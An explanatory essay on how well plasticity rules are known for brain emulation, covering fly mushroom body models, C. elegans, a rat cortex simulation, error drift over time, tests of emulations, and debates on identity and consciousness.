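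Ye and colleagues found 70 good rules with very different formulas. In 34 of them, the only term was the sending neuron's spike. Each spike changes the synapse by an amount that depends on the types of the two neurons, whatever the receiving neuron does, which is very different from Hebb's idea. These 34 rules averaged 65% correct, and the best of them reached 70%. The best rule overall had five terms, including one for reward, and reached 72%. Mice score roughly 60 to 73% on comparable tasks. Each score in the final test came from 400 trials, so it could easily be off by two percentage points through chance. The task therefore cannot distinguish a one-term rule from a five-term rule.

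They suggest that degeneracy may explain why experiments on the same type of synapse in the visual cortex sometimes report contradictory forms of plasticity. Differences in calcium levels and other laboratory conditions could also explain the contradictions. The search also excluded rules that depend on the synapse's present strength, as the rule in Mehta's flies seemed to, and rules that work over seconds, as BTSP does.

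### Experiments that would narrow the choice

The most useful change might be to record from the first trial onwards, because the differences between rules disappear late in learning in the worked example, Linderman's saturated synapse and Portes's simulations. Nayebi's results support continuing to record at intervals until learning is complete. An experimenter can also restart learning by reversing what the animal has learned. When the odds of reward changed in the fly experiment, the synapses had to adjust again, which gave the fitting procedure new information about the rule.

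Perturbations help because they put a circuit in conditions where the candidate rules make different predictions, as the second input did above. Linderman and colleagues suggest simulating these rules, finding the activity pattern for which their predictions differ most, and imposing that pattern on the real neurons. Switching the decoder in a brain-machine interface works similarly. Light-sensitive channels would let an experimenter impose activity that the animal would never produce by itself, but a rule measured under such unnatural conditions might not be the one that matters in daily life.

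A perturbation can mislead a modeller who has the wrong connection strengths. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) built two simulated networks with different connections but the same internal activity and outputs, even when their inputs were noisy. When both were trained with the same learning rule, one network's progress stalled for a while and the other's did not. So if an emulation learns differently from the original brain, the error may be in *F* or in connection strengths that looked right because the activity matched.

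Measuring synaptic strengths directly would remove much of this ambiguity. Ramesh's different rules produced matching output, but measurements of the synapses would have told them apart. The difficulty is noise, because much of the change in a synapse's size seems to be spontaneous. Suppose one rule predicts an average strengthening of 10%, another predicts 18%, and each synapse also varies at random by 30%. Measuring a single synapse would barely help to tell the rules apart. The average of 225 synapses would have a standard error of 30 / √225 = 2 percentage points, small enough to separate the two predictions. This works only if the 225 synapses follow the same rule, so the experimenter must also know each synapse's type and position on the dendrite.

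Several rules may still fit the data, but a modeller does not have to pick one. In simulation-based inference, a program runs a simulator with many different settings and estimates which of them are compatible with the data. Detailed simulations can take a lot of computation, but Krouglova, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators*, needed up to 100 times fewer of them after training their program on a simplified version that takes less computation. One of their test cases was a network with synaptic plasticity. The modeller could then run an emulation with each of the remaining rules. The choice of rule makes no practical difference where the emulations behave alike, and the modeller can use any differences between them to choose the next experiment.

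## Which models of real brain circuits can already learn?

In a few brain circuits, researchers have measured a plasticity rule well enough for modellers to add it to a model of the real wiring. The best example is the mushroom body, the fruit fly's learning centre. Modellers have made much less progress with the roundworm *C. elegans*, although biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In a simulated piece of rat cortex, modellers instead applied one rule, extrapolated from slice experiments, to millions of synapses.

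### The fly's mushroom body

Flies use the mushroom body to learn which smells predict reward or punishment. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) traced its wiring in one adult female. On each side of the brain, about 2,000 Kenyon cells represent odours. Each Kenyon cell receives smell signals from an average of six projection neurons and fires only if several of them are active at once. One large neuron, called APL, inhibits all the Kenyon cells, so any one odour activates only a small percentage of them.

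The axons of the Kenyon cells run side by side in bundles, and the mushroom body's output neurons collect signals along them. Some output neurons attract the fly to an odour and others repel it. Each type of dopamine neuron covers a particular stretch of the bundles, which matches the stretch where certain output neurons collect signals. These matching stretches divide the bundles into 15 compartments. A Kenyon cell passes through several compartments, so its synapses can be weak in one and strong in another.

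This layout suits a modeller because much of the learning takes place at one kind of connection, from Kenyon cells to output neurons.

### The measured rule

In *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) paired an odour with activation of particular dopamine neurons. The synapses from the Kenyon cells that responded to the odour weakened, and the flies learned. The effect depended on whether the odour or the dopamine came first, and dopamine acted only in the compartment where it was released.

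It may seem odd that learning weakens synapses. But the dopamine neurons that signal punishment mostly serve compartments whose output neurons attract the fly. When those outputs weaken for one odour, the neurons that repel the fly win. In its simplest form the rule is:

Δ*w* = −*η* × (Kenyon cell activity) × (dopamine)

The rule has the three-factor form but omits the postsynaptic factor, the output neuron's firing, so it is not Hebbian.

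Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, tested how the timing of dopamine neuron activity affects what freely moving flies learn about an odour. They engineered flies in which red light switched on one type of dopamine neuron, and gave them ten seconds of an odour with three one-second flashes. If the flashes came within 30 seconds of the odour's start, the flies later avoided the odour. If the flashes came 20 to 60 seconds before the odour started, the flies were later attracted to it, perhaps because an odour that follows punishment signals that the punishment is over.

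*Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning* (Handler, Graham and colleagues, 2019) linked this reversal to the synapses. Kenyon cells have two dopamine receptors, DopR1 and DopR2, which work through different messenger molecules and help determine whether a synapse weakens or strengthens. By changing the order of odour and dopamine, the researchers could create an association and reverse it from one trial to the next.

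Davidson, Kaushik and Hige (2023), in *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons*, confirmed that Kenyon cells release less neurotransmitter after an odour is paired with dopamine, and only in the compartments that received the dopamine. They expected the calcium that triggers release to fall too, but the total in the axon bundles did not change. In single boutons, calcium fell where the response to the odour had been strong and rose where it had been weak. A simple rule that reproduces the average drop in release could therefore be wrong for many individual synapses.

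### Two odours that share cells

Suppose odours A and B each activate 100 Kenyon cells, and 10 of these cells respond to both. Every cell has a synapse of strength 1 on the same output neuron, whose activity attracts the fly to an odour, so each odour gives this neuron an input of 100. Punishment then halves the strength of the synapses from all 100 cells that respond to A. The input from A falls by 50%, to 50. Odour B has 90 synapses at full strength and 10 at half strength, so its input is 90 + 5 = 95, a drop of 5%.

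If training weakens the synapses by a fraction *d*, and a fraction *s* of the other odour's cells also respond to the trained one, the other odour loses *s* × *d* of its input. If A and B shared 50 cells, B would lose 25%, and the fly might begin to avoid it too. Hige and colleagues found that the overlap between odours determines how far a memory spreads from one to the other.

Small overlaps also protect old memories. If the fly now learns to avoid B as well, the strengths of the 10 shared synapses halve again, to 0.25. Each odour then produces an input of 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25 = 47.5, so learning about B has hardly changed the memory of A.

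### Different rates in different compartments

Aso and Rubin repeated their experiment with dopamine neurons that together reach 11 of the 15 compartments and found large differences. The table combines their results with training times from *Nitric oxide acts as a cotransmitter in a subset of dopaminergic neurons*.

| Compartment | What the fly learns | Training needed | How long the memory lasts | After learning about a second odour |
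|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ1pedc | Avoidance | One 10-second session | Mostly gone after a day; gone after four days even with ten sessions | Only the newer memory remains |
| α3 | Avoidance | Ten one-minute sessions | At least four days | Not tested |
| α1 | Attraction | One one-minute session | At least a day | Both memories remain |

The α1 and α3 compartments lie along the axons of the same Kenyon cells, so differences between Kenyon cells cannot explain why one compartment learns much faster than the other. *Nitric oxide acts as a cotransmitter* attributes some of the variation between compartments to chemicals that certain dopamine neurons release along with dopamine.

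The differences can change what a fly does. When Aso and Rubin activated the dopamine neurons of α1 and γ1pedc together during one odour, the flies strongly avoided the odour straight afterwards but approached it a day later. Two memories that fade at different speeds would produce this. In an invented example, avoidance starts at 8 and halves every six hours, while attraction starts at 3 and halves every two days. The fly avoids the odour at first, but after a day avoidance is down to 0.5 and attraction is still about 2.1, so the fly approaches. A model with one rate of forgetting for all compartments could not do this, because both memories would shrink by the same proportion and the stronger one would stay stronger.

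### What the wiring leaves out

The connectome shows which Kenyon cells an odour can reach, which output neurons they contact and which compartments each dopamine neuron serves. To make the circuit learn, a modeller also needs:

- the amount by which one pairing weakens a synapse;
- the time window, and what happens when dopamine comes first;
- the speed at which a weakened synapse recovers, both on its own and when dopamine arrives without the odour;
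- the share of Kenyon cells that an odour activates;
- the behaviour that each output neuron promotes.

All of these come from experiments on living flies, and nobody has measured them in every compartment.

Modellers usually fill the gaps with a simple formula. One model of the fly larva, which has only 72 Kenyon cells, appears in *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging*. Each spike of a Kenyon cell sets an eligibility trace *e* at its synapses to 1, and a spike from a dopamine neuron then weakens each synapse in proportion to what is left of the trace:

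Δ*w* = −*α* *e* *R*

Here *α* is the learning rate and *R* is the reinforcement signal. Dopamine that arrived before the odour would have no effect, because there would be no trace yet, whereas in Aso and Rubin's adult flies it produced attraction.

Such formulas can still make correct predictions. An earlier circuit model by Springer and Nawrot assumed that a single pairing reduces the input from Kenyon cells to the output neuron of γ1pedc. *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons* reports that imaging in living flies later confirmed the drop. But *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) points out that learning models rarely include APL or DPM, another giant neuron of the mushroom body, and that the models differ on whether the output neuron's activity helps trigger the change.

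### Learning in a whole-brain fly model

Most of these models cover only the mushroom body and feed it artificial odour signals. Asis instead added plasticity to the Shiu model of the whole fly brain, where odours reach the Kenyon cells through the mapped wiring. Only the 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons could change. Each pairing of odour and punishment changed a connection by:

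Δ*w* = −*η* *e* *d* *w*<sub>0</sub>

Here *e* is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, *d* is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the original strength, and *η* is 0.000005. After each trial, the connection recovers 1% of what it has lost. If a Kenyon cell fires 20 times a second and the dopamine neurons fire 100 times a second, one pairing removes 0.000005 × 20 × 100 = 1% of the original strength. After 30 pairings, the connection has lost about 26%, since recovery has undone part of the change.

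Before training, the output neurons that attract the fly fired 11.3 times a second in response to the punished odour. After 30 pairings they fired 0.3 times a second. The response to an unpunished odour changed about 13% as much, close to the 10% in the worked example. The two simulated odours also overlapped to a similar degree, with 5.7% of the Kenyon cells that responded to either odour responding to both, compared with 10 out of 190, or 5.3%, in the example. When Asis made the rule use the activity of randomly chosen Kenyon cells instead of the right ones, almost nothing changed.

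The trained network learned to avoid a second odour 85.5% as strongly as an untrained network did, and it kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. This resembles the α1 compartment more than γ1pedc, where flies kept only the newer memory. The model cannot reproduce this difference between compartments because it applied one average dopamine signal to the attracting output neurons in all of them.

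Asis then connected the network to a simulated body and alternated punishment after the odour with punishment before it. A rule that could only weaken synapses got stuck after one cycle. In all four cycles, a rule based on Handler's timing results slowed the fly from 2.14 millimetres a second to about 0.2 when punishment followed the odour, and brought it back to nearly full speed when punishment came first. But punishment before the odour, which creates attraction in untrained living flies, did not make an untrained simulated fly any faster.

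Asis had to make many choices that the connectome does not settle:

- The model has no sense of pain, so punishment meant driving 12 dopamine neurons directly.
- A group of 44 excitatory neurons merged all odours into one response, probably because real ones also connect through electrical synapses, which the model lacks. Asis reversed their effect.
- Too few Kenyon cells then responded, so Asis multiplied the strength of their inputs by eight. With a factor of six, the network learned about half as much from the first odour and about a quarter as much from the second.
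- Dropping connections of fewer than five synapses changed a conclusion. With them, learning about the second odour disturbed the first memory less than an equal period without training, and without them it disturbed the memory more.

Asis did not test other values of *η*. The network also could not learn from reward, because simulated sugar activated none of its 307 reward dopamine neurons. Within these limits, the whole-brain model forms a specific memory using a measured kind of rule on real wiring. Asis also lists four public software projects that add learning to fly connectome models, one of which covers the whole nervous system of a male.

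### A model that works only with the wrong cells

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines how much such results depend on the values modellers choose. Liu's model of the mushroom body learned 60 odours in sequence, each paired at random with reward or punishment, under 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured quantities. Liu compared the real wiring with shuffled versions.

The fly has separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. Mixing up their targets in the model did not improve learning under any setting, and it damaged learning in 88% of the settings in which the model learned well.

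Whether the real wiring learned better than shuffled wiring depended on which Kenyon cells were active. Calcium imaging suggests that one of the three main classes of Kenyon cell, α′β′, makes up about 44% of the cells that respond to an odour. When Liu set the share near that figure, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings, while versions with shuffled connections to the output neurons did so in 34% and 28% of settings. The model with the real wiring learned well, and beat the shuffled versions, only when the α′β′ share was much smaller than the imaging suggests.

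Liu doesn't conclude that the fly is badly wired. More likely, the model lacks something, such as inhibition from APL that treats the classes differently, or misrepresents what the α′β′ compartments do. Adjusting unknown values until the network learns can hide the missing part. Asis reduced this risk by fixing the main settings before the learning tests, but that cannot show whether the right classes of Kenyon cell were active.

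### The worm *C. elegans*

In 1986, White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. The worm still has not been emulated, which suggests that wiring is not the main obstacle.

The worm can learn. It moves backwards when someone taps its dish, and the response shrinks with repeated taps. If the taps come in blocks with rests between them, the effect lasts at least a day. Rankin's group found that this longer memory goes with a loss of one type of glutamate receptor, the kind of synaptic change that a plasticity rule describes. Worms also learn which salt concentration to seek based on where they have found food.

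Animals store some of what they learn outside their synapses. A worm remembers the temperature at which it grew up with food and tends to return to it. One pair of its sensory neurons, called AFD, starts to respond near that temperature. In 2016, Kobayashi and colleagues grew these neurons by themselves in a dish and found that they still adjusted to the temperature they had experienced. A model that changed only the worm's synapses would miss this memory.

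The worm's neurons also influence one another without synapses, through small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and watched the rest of the brain respond. The responses differed from those predicted from the wiring, partly because of signals outside synapses. A map of these responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. To work out *post* or *m* in the general plasticity rule, a modeller needs to know which cells receive each neuropeptide, and the wiring diagram does not contain that information.

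The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung described a further obstacle in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his book *Connectome* in Scientific American. The worm's 302 neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons needs its own model. Most of the neurons don't fire spikes, and they are harder to record from than a mouse's. Seung thought that the models of the cells might contain more information than the connectome. He added that the wiring diagram did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit. Biologists have since identified the neurotransmitters of most worm neurons, but the same neurotransmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors.

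In the fly, a learning rule measured once can apply to the synapses of hundreds of similar Kenyon cells, while in the worm, a rule measured at one neuron may apply only to that neuron and its twin. A smaller brain can therefore need nearly as many experiments as a larger one with many neurons of each type.

Simulations of the worm remain partial. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, which connects detailed model neurons to a simulated three-dimensional body and environment. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, which form a circuit linking sensation to movement. The review treats it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a copy of the whole nervous system.

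### A patch of rat cortex

*Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* (Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 211,712 neurons in 2.4 cubic millimetres of rat somatosensory cortex. The simulated neurons have branching dendrites with ion channels, and connected pairs share about four synapses on average. Synapses between excitatory cells follow the rule of Chindemi and colleagues, a version of the calcium-threshold model in which the simulated channels determine how much calcium enters. When a synapse strengthens, it gains AMPA current and releases neurotransmitter more readily, so long-term plasticity also changes its short-term behaviour. The researchers set the calcium concentration around the cells to about 1 mM, near the level in a living brain.

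Over ten minutes of simulated time, they then fed the network ten patterns of activity in random order through fibres from the thalamus, which passes on signals from the senses. Fewer than 18% of connections changed, mostly in the first one or two minutes. Connections weakened more often than they strengthened, but the increases were larger, and the firing rates of excitatory cells stayed steady. Afterwards the network responded more reliably, and its responses differed more from one pattern to another. The network learned only in a limited sense, since it had no task, reward or behaviour.

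Firing stayed steady even though Ecker and colleagues didn't add the fast stabilizing mechanism that Hebbian rules usually need. In a separate run, they made synapses release more neurotransmitter, which drove the network into synchronized bursts. The calcium rule weakened the synapses on average, and the bursts stopped within a minute of simulated time.

For comparison, the researchers applied a standard spike-pair rule to the same 35 million excitatory spikes. It kept changing synapses at the same pace for the whole ten minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the calcium rule, because they kept the spike-pair rule out of the running network, where it would probably have caused runaway firing.

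The stability depends on several assumptions. Every synapse began fully weak or fully strong, in proportions the researchers set for each connection type, and drifts back to one of those states without new calcium. Injected noise, tuned to match the firing of living rats, kept the neurons active. Inhibitory synapses did not learn. The plasticity rule is an extrapolation for most connection types. The ten-minute simulation was also too short to reveal a slow drift in firing rates, which would matter in an emulation that ran for weeks.

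### Seung's objections to large simulations

The cortex model comes from the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which Henry Markram, known for his spike-order experiments, began with IBM in 2005. In 2009 he promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and later that year he called a rival's simulated cat brain a "scam". Seung replied that the charge could apply to Blue Brain too, since anyone can run a huge number of equations and say the result resembles a brain. He wrote that the project's potentially fatal flaw was "the lack of a well-defined criterion for judging success".

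Seung also criticized how Blue Brain modeled connections and learning. It assumed that synapses form at random where axons and dendrites happen to touch, although researchers had already found exceptions. Its neurons were sophisticated, but its models of learning were much cruder. They adjusted the strengths of existing synapses but left out the growth of new synapses and branches, as well as signals that travel outside synapses. Seung thought that if these signals turned out to be essential, they might undermine the whole idea of building a brain from its connectome.

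He wrote before anyone had a connectome of the cortex, and Ecker and colleagues have since answered part of his criticism. Their plasticity rule draws on measurements from living tissue, and they report that their simulation's predictions agreed with the MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex. But agreement with the map and steady firing are both weak tests of the rule, because many different rules could produce either. Their model also changes only existing synapses.

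The fly models could be tested more strictly. Asis's network predicts that after a fly has learned to avoid two odours in turn, the output neurons that drive attraction will respond weakly to both. Experimenters could check this by training real flies on the same odours and imaging calcium in one compartment at a time.

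## How close to the brain's own rule must an emulation's rule be?

No existing model that learns uses exactly the rule of the brain it copies. For example, Asis's fly network applies one average dopamine signal to compartments that learn at very different rates in the animal. An error like this may hardly show in a short test, but the damage depends on how long the emulation runs because the rule keeps acting on the same synapses.

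### Small errors over a long time

Suppose that a scan captures every synaptic strength correctly but the rule is slightly wrong. Each hour, it gives a random 0.1% of the synapses a strength they would not have had in the original brain. After *t* hours, the share of synapses that the error has never touched is:

0.999<sup>*t*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*t*/1000</sup>

After a day, 98% of the synapses are untouched, and 85% are after a week. Half are still untouched after about 29 days, and fewer than two in 10,000 are after a year. The rate of 0.1% an hour is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

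The effect on a memory depends on how many of its synapses it needs. If a memory needed all of its 100 synapses, it would have a 50% chance of surviving seven hours. If any 20 of the 100 were enough, it would typically last more than two months.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's noise, which includes random fluctuations in its synapses. Over a long run, that standard is too weak if the errors all point the same way. If each synapse varies at random by 1% of its strength every hour, and the wrong rule adds 0.1% in the same direction every hour, the error in any single hour is a tenth of the noise. Because random changes partly cancel, the noise and the error both reach about 10% after 100 hours. After 900 hours, the noise has reached 30% and the error 90%. A neuron with 10,000 synapses also averages the noise away almost completely,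 while an error in the same direction at all of them changes its total input by the same percentage.

Stabilising processes could limit such an error. Many proposed rules pull a synapse back towards a target strength. If the pull removes 1% of any deviation each hour, the error in this example levels off at 10%, because at that point the pull removes as much as the wrong rule adds. The copy might also relearn whatever it keeps using.

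But errors can cause more errors, because a synapse with the wrong strength alters the spikes that change other synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed, so a very small disturbance can sometimes affect behaviour. Suppose the share of synapses rewritten each hour starts at 0.1%, as before, but rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 10% of synapses that are already wrong. Half of all synapses would then be wrong after about nine days instead of 29.

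Nobody knows which of these effects would dominate in a whole brain. In simulations by Huehne and colleagues, some nearly identical rules led to very different wiring, which is a reason to worry.

### No rule, a rough rule or a tuned rule

A modeller who doesn't know the brain's rule could leave plasticity out. The copy could not form new lasting memories, but its old ones would not drift, and its limits would be clear in advance.

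A rough rule would let the copy learn something but could damage its existing memories. With constants taken from neurons in a dish, the pair-based STDP rule strengthens synapses under conditions in which Inglebert and colleagues found no change. Ordinary background firing would then keep altering the copy's memories. For someone who mainly wants to preserve those memories, this could be worse than having no rule.

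A modeller could limit the damage by allowing plasticity only where experiments have measured the rule, as Asis did in the fly's learning centre, or by restarting the copy from the scan at intervals. In the first example above, a copy restarted every eight hours would never have more than 0.8% of its synapses wrong, but each restart would erase whatever it had learned since the last one.

The remaining option is to adjust a rule until the copy learns as the original did. This can produce errors that don't show at first. The fly described earlier formed two memories of one odour, an avoidance that started at 8 and an attraction that started at 3 but faded much more slowly. A modeller unaware of the second memory might fit a single avoidance that starts at 5 and halves every three hours. This matches the fly at the start of the test and six hours later, when its net avoidance is about 1.25.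 After a day, the model predicts that the fly will hardly react to the odour, but the real fly approaches it.

Tuning also gives no guarantee about the synapses, as Mehta and colleagues' simulations showed.

### How to tell whether a substitute is good enough

A model can match an animal's behaviour without having the right mechanism. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues trained the link between a worm's connectome and a fly's body, and the model walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can hardly contain a program for walking on six, and the training must have supplied what was missing. Someone who judged the model only by how it walked could have taken it for a good copy of a fly. In the same way, a learning rule with enough adjustable parameters could match an animal's learning on the tasks used to tune it, even if the animal's synapses follow a different rule.

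Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of the main problems in brain emulation. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. One of their scales grades a model by its "learning horizon", from no learning through seconds and days to years. Little data exists for the longer horizons because recordings that cover most of a brain last only minutes to hours.

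The most direct test would be to teach the copy something new alongside living animals. The usual scanning methods destroy the brain, so the copy could be compared with the original animal's relatives instead. The modeller should settle on the rule before anyone chooses the tasks. Suppose mice need 40 trials on average to learn a task, with a standard deviation of 8. A copy that needs 50 is within the normal range, and one that needs 80 is not. A copy with a wrong rule could still fall within the range by luck, so it should be tested on several tasks. If it had a one-in-three chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks, its chance of passing all five would be 1 in 243.

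The tests should also last for weeks and include both old and new memories. At an error rate of 0.1% an hour, an emulation would rewrite only 2.4% of its synapses in a one-day test.

Perturbations make the test harder to pass by luck. During training, the experimenter could silence the same neurons or delay the reward in both the copy and the animals. A copy that still learned when dopamine reached its striatum five seconds late would have the wrong rule there even if its everyday behaviour looked normal.

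Modellers can also practise on artificial brains, where they can look up the right answer. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip that engineers understood completely, and the methods failed to reveal how the chip processed information. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* uses a similar idea to improve such methods. Its software grows virtual neural tissue and generates the kind of data a laboratory would collect, including simulated electron micrographs. Contestants try to reconstruct the circuit from the data, and the organisers score the result on its structure, activity and behaviour. The tissue becomes more complex with each level, much as programmers once trained computer vision on letters and numbers before moving on to harder pictures.

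An organiser could also hide a plasticity rule in the virtual tissue and ask contestants to predict how the circuit would change after a week of new input. A method that failed on clean simulated data would almost certainly fail on a real brain. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works on real brains, because real synapses may follow a kind of rule the organiser never thought to include.

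### What the copy is for

Carboncopies notes that the right tests depend on the goal. For a medical implant that replaces part or all of a patient's brain, it wants evidence that the patient's abilities and sense of self survive, and it adds that how to measure this depends partly on one's views about the philosophy of mind. A drug company testing a treatment on an emulated brain would not care whose brain it was, but would need the emulation to accurately reproduce the steps on which the drug acts.

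Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap sets out ranked success criteria. The lowest are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The rest concern a running emulation. The last column gives what each criterion seems to imply for plasticity, which the roadmap mostly leaves unstated.

| Criterion | What the emulation must do | What this asks of the plasticity rule |
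|---|---|---|
| Functional brain emulation | Produce basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Keep the network stable; a short run may need no rule |
| Species-generic emulation | Show the species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn | Learn as well as a typical member of the species |
| Individual emulation | Resemble the original brain's activity more than any other brain's, and keep most of its memories and skills | Also leave old memories intact while learning |
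| Social role-fit emulation | Do a job, or in the extreme case convince people who knew the original | Learn the job at a normal speed, or change as friends would expect |
| Mind emulation | Have the same kind of experiences as the original | Depends on the theory of consciousness |
| Personal identity emulation | Be a continuation of the original person | Depends on the theory of identity |

A fixed-synapse copy of a person could keep the memories and skills required of an individual emulation, yet fail the roadmap's lower, species-generic criterion because it could not learn. The requirement that a copy resemble the original more than it resembles anyone else is lenient, because a copy with half its synapses wrong would probably still be more like the original than like a stranger.

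Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the last three criteria as poorly understood, but these matter most to someone who hopes to live on as an emulation.

### Would a copy that learns differently be the same person?

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of whether a copy would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the person it was copied from. On the first, he imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly what the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. He concludes that consciousness would remain, because he finds the alternatives unlikely. If it vanished at a single replacement, it would depend on one tiny part, and if it faded gradually, a person could lose most of their experience without noticing. He also concludes that a complete copy with the same causal organisation would be conscious.

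This argument applies only if the parts do everything the neurons did, including changing with use. A part with the wrong plasticity rule would behave correctly on the first day but differently a month later, and the person might well notice. So the argument doesn't directly support the claim that a copy with a different rule would be conscious, though it isn't evidence against that claim either.

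On the second question, Chalmers gives an argument on each side. If a machine copied Dave's brain without harming it, most people would say the biological Dave was still Dave and the digital one was a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the original should turn the copy into Dave. But suppose surgeons replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He would seem to survive each step, and so the whole process. If he could survive it over years, he could presumably survive it over hours or seconds, and it is unclear why replacing the whole brain at once should kill him. Chalmers is inclined to think Dave would survive an instant copy but is not sure, and considers gradual replacement the safest method.

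Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 34% favoured psychological theories, which require continuity of memories and other mental states, and 17% favoured biological theories, which require the survival of the brain or body. If a biological theory is right, no software copy is the original person, whatever its plasticity rule. If a psychological theory is right, the scan connects the copy to the original's past, and the plasticity rule determines whether that continuity lasts. A copy with fixed synapses would keep the original's memories but could not remember its own previous day. A drifting rule would let a copy form new memories but gradually erase those of childhood.

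A change in the learning rule alone would not necessarily end a person's existence. Chalmers considers someone who enhances their mind until it has a wholly different architecture. He thinks it is reasonable to say that they survive if the change is gradual and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. A copy made from a scan would switch to its new rule all at once, but the rule's effects would still build up gradually.

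The copy's own opinion would not settle the question. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, one respondent pointed out that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about surviving as a copy would, by definition, still be enthusiastic.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a connectome would preserve even a person's temperament. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that can change how a neuron fires or switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can make someone calm, excited or sleepy, probably without altering any connections. An energetic person's copy might therefore be sluggish, or might have no desires and so do nothing.

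Mandelbaum objects to copies made from the wiring alone, and the finer levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap do include the chemicals he lists. But he argues that going below the level of the neuron removes much of emulation's appeal, which was the prospect of copying a brain without understanding it. Several of those chemicals act as third factors in plasticity, so a copy without them would lose both its temperament and its ability to learn from reward. He also takes seriously the theory that consciousness depends on the brain's specific biology. If that is true, no computer copy would be conscious, however well it learned.

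### Can something feel if it cannot learn?

In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues (2019) propose that the brain learns to be conscious. A thermostat responds to temperature without being aware of it, but a brain, they suggest, becomes aware by learning to represent its own states to itself. It does this as it constantly and unconsciously tries to predict its own activity, the results of its actions and the behaviour of other people. Their conditions for consciousness include "continuously learning systems", great processing power and a rich social environment.

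A fixed-synapse copy of an adult would have all the self-knowledge the original had acquired but would no longer update it. If consciousness needs only the results of learning, the copy could be conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues seem to require more, since they describe experience as the product of ongoing learning. They acknowledge that there is little evidence that the brain learns about itself this way. A copy with an approximate plasticity rule would have a better chance of meeting their conditions, because their theory requires learning by prediction but no particular formula.

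Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues on different grounds that consciousness is linked to learning. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what the system reports or does. But a system that never changes could in principle be replaced by a different one that gives the same outputs, such as an enormous lookup table. A theory that calls the system conscious and the table unconscious then makes different predictions about two systems with identical outputs, which Hoel counts as a refutation. A theory that goes only by the outputs could never be shown to be wrong, and so has no content. He argues that a theory based on continual learning avoids both problems. He concludes that language models, whose connections stay fixed while people use them, are not conscious.

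A fixed-synapse emulation does not learn continually either, so the same reasoning seems to rule out its being conscious. But the argument assumes that a testable theory of consciousness exists, and a being might have feelings that no theory could confirm. One could also object that a brain with a fixed plasticity rule is one large function from everything it has sensed to what it does next. A far larger lookup table could imitate that function, so learning would not exempt the brain from the argument.

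The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect learning to consciousness more cautiously. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020), written with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, they propose that an open-ended kind of learning is a sign that an animal species has become conscious. An animal that has it can learn about new combinations of features, build chains of associations, link events separated in time, and quickly revise how much it values something. They argue that evolution could not have produced such learning without eight other capacities that together are enough for consciousness, including selective attention, binding features into whole objects and distinguishing oneself from the world. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates, octopuses and fruit flies probably have this kind of learning, and that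 roundworms do not.

Birch and colleagues say that this sign can identify conscious animals but cannot rule out consciousness in others, so a copy's inability to learn would not show that it lacked consciousness. They also limit the sign to animals that evolved, because engineers might build a machine that learned in this way without the eight capacities. Learning well would therefore not prove that a copy was conscious either. It would be better to look for the eight capacities themselves. A fixed-synapse copy of a person could have most of them, since they largely concern how a brain handles the present. The types of learning on the list would still be a demanding test of a plasticity rule.

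In a later paper in *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) argue that the evolution of this learning drove and enabled the effects of consciousness on behaviour. This claim about evolution does not settle whether an individual must be able to learn in order to feel. People can also learn without awareness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, describes evidence that people can acquire fears from things they never consciously perceived.

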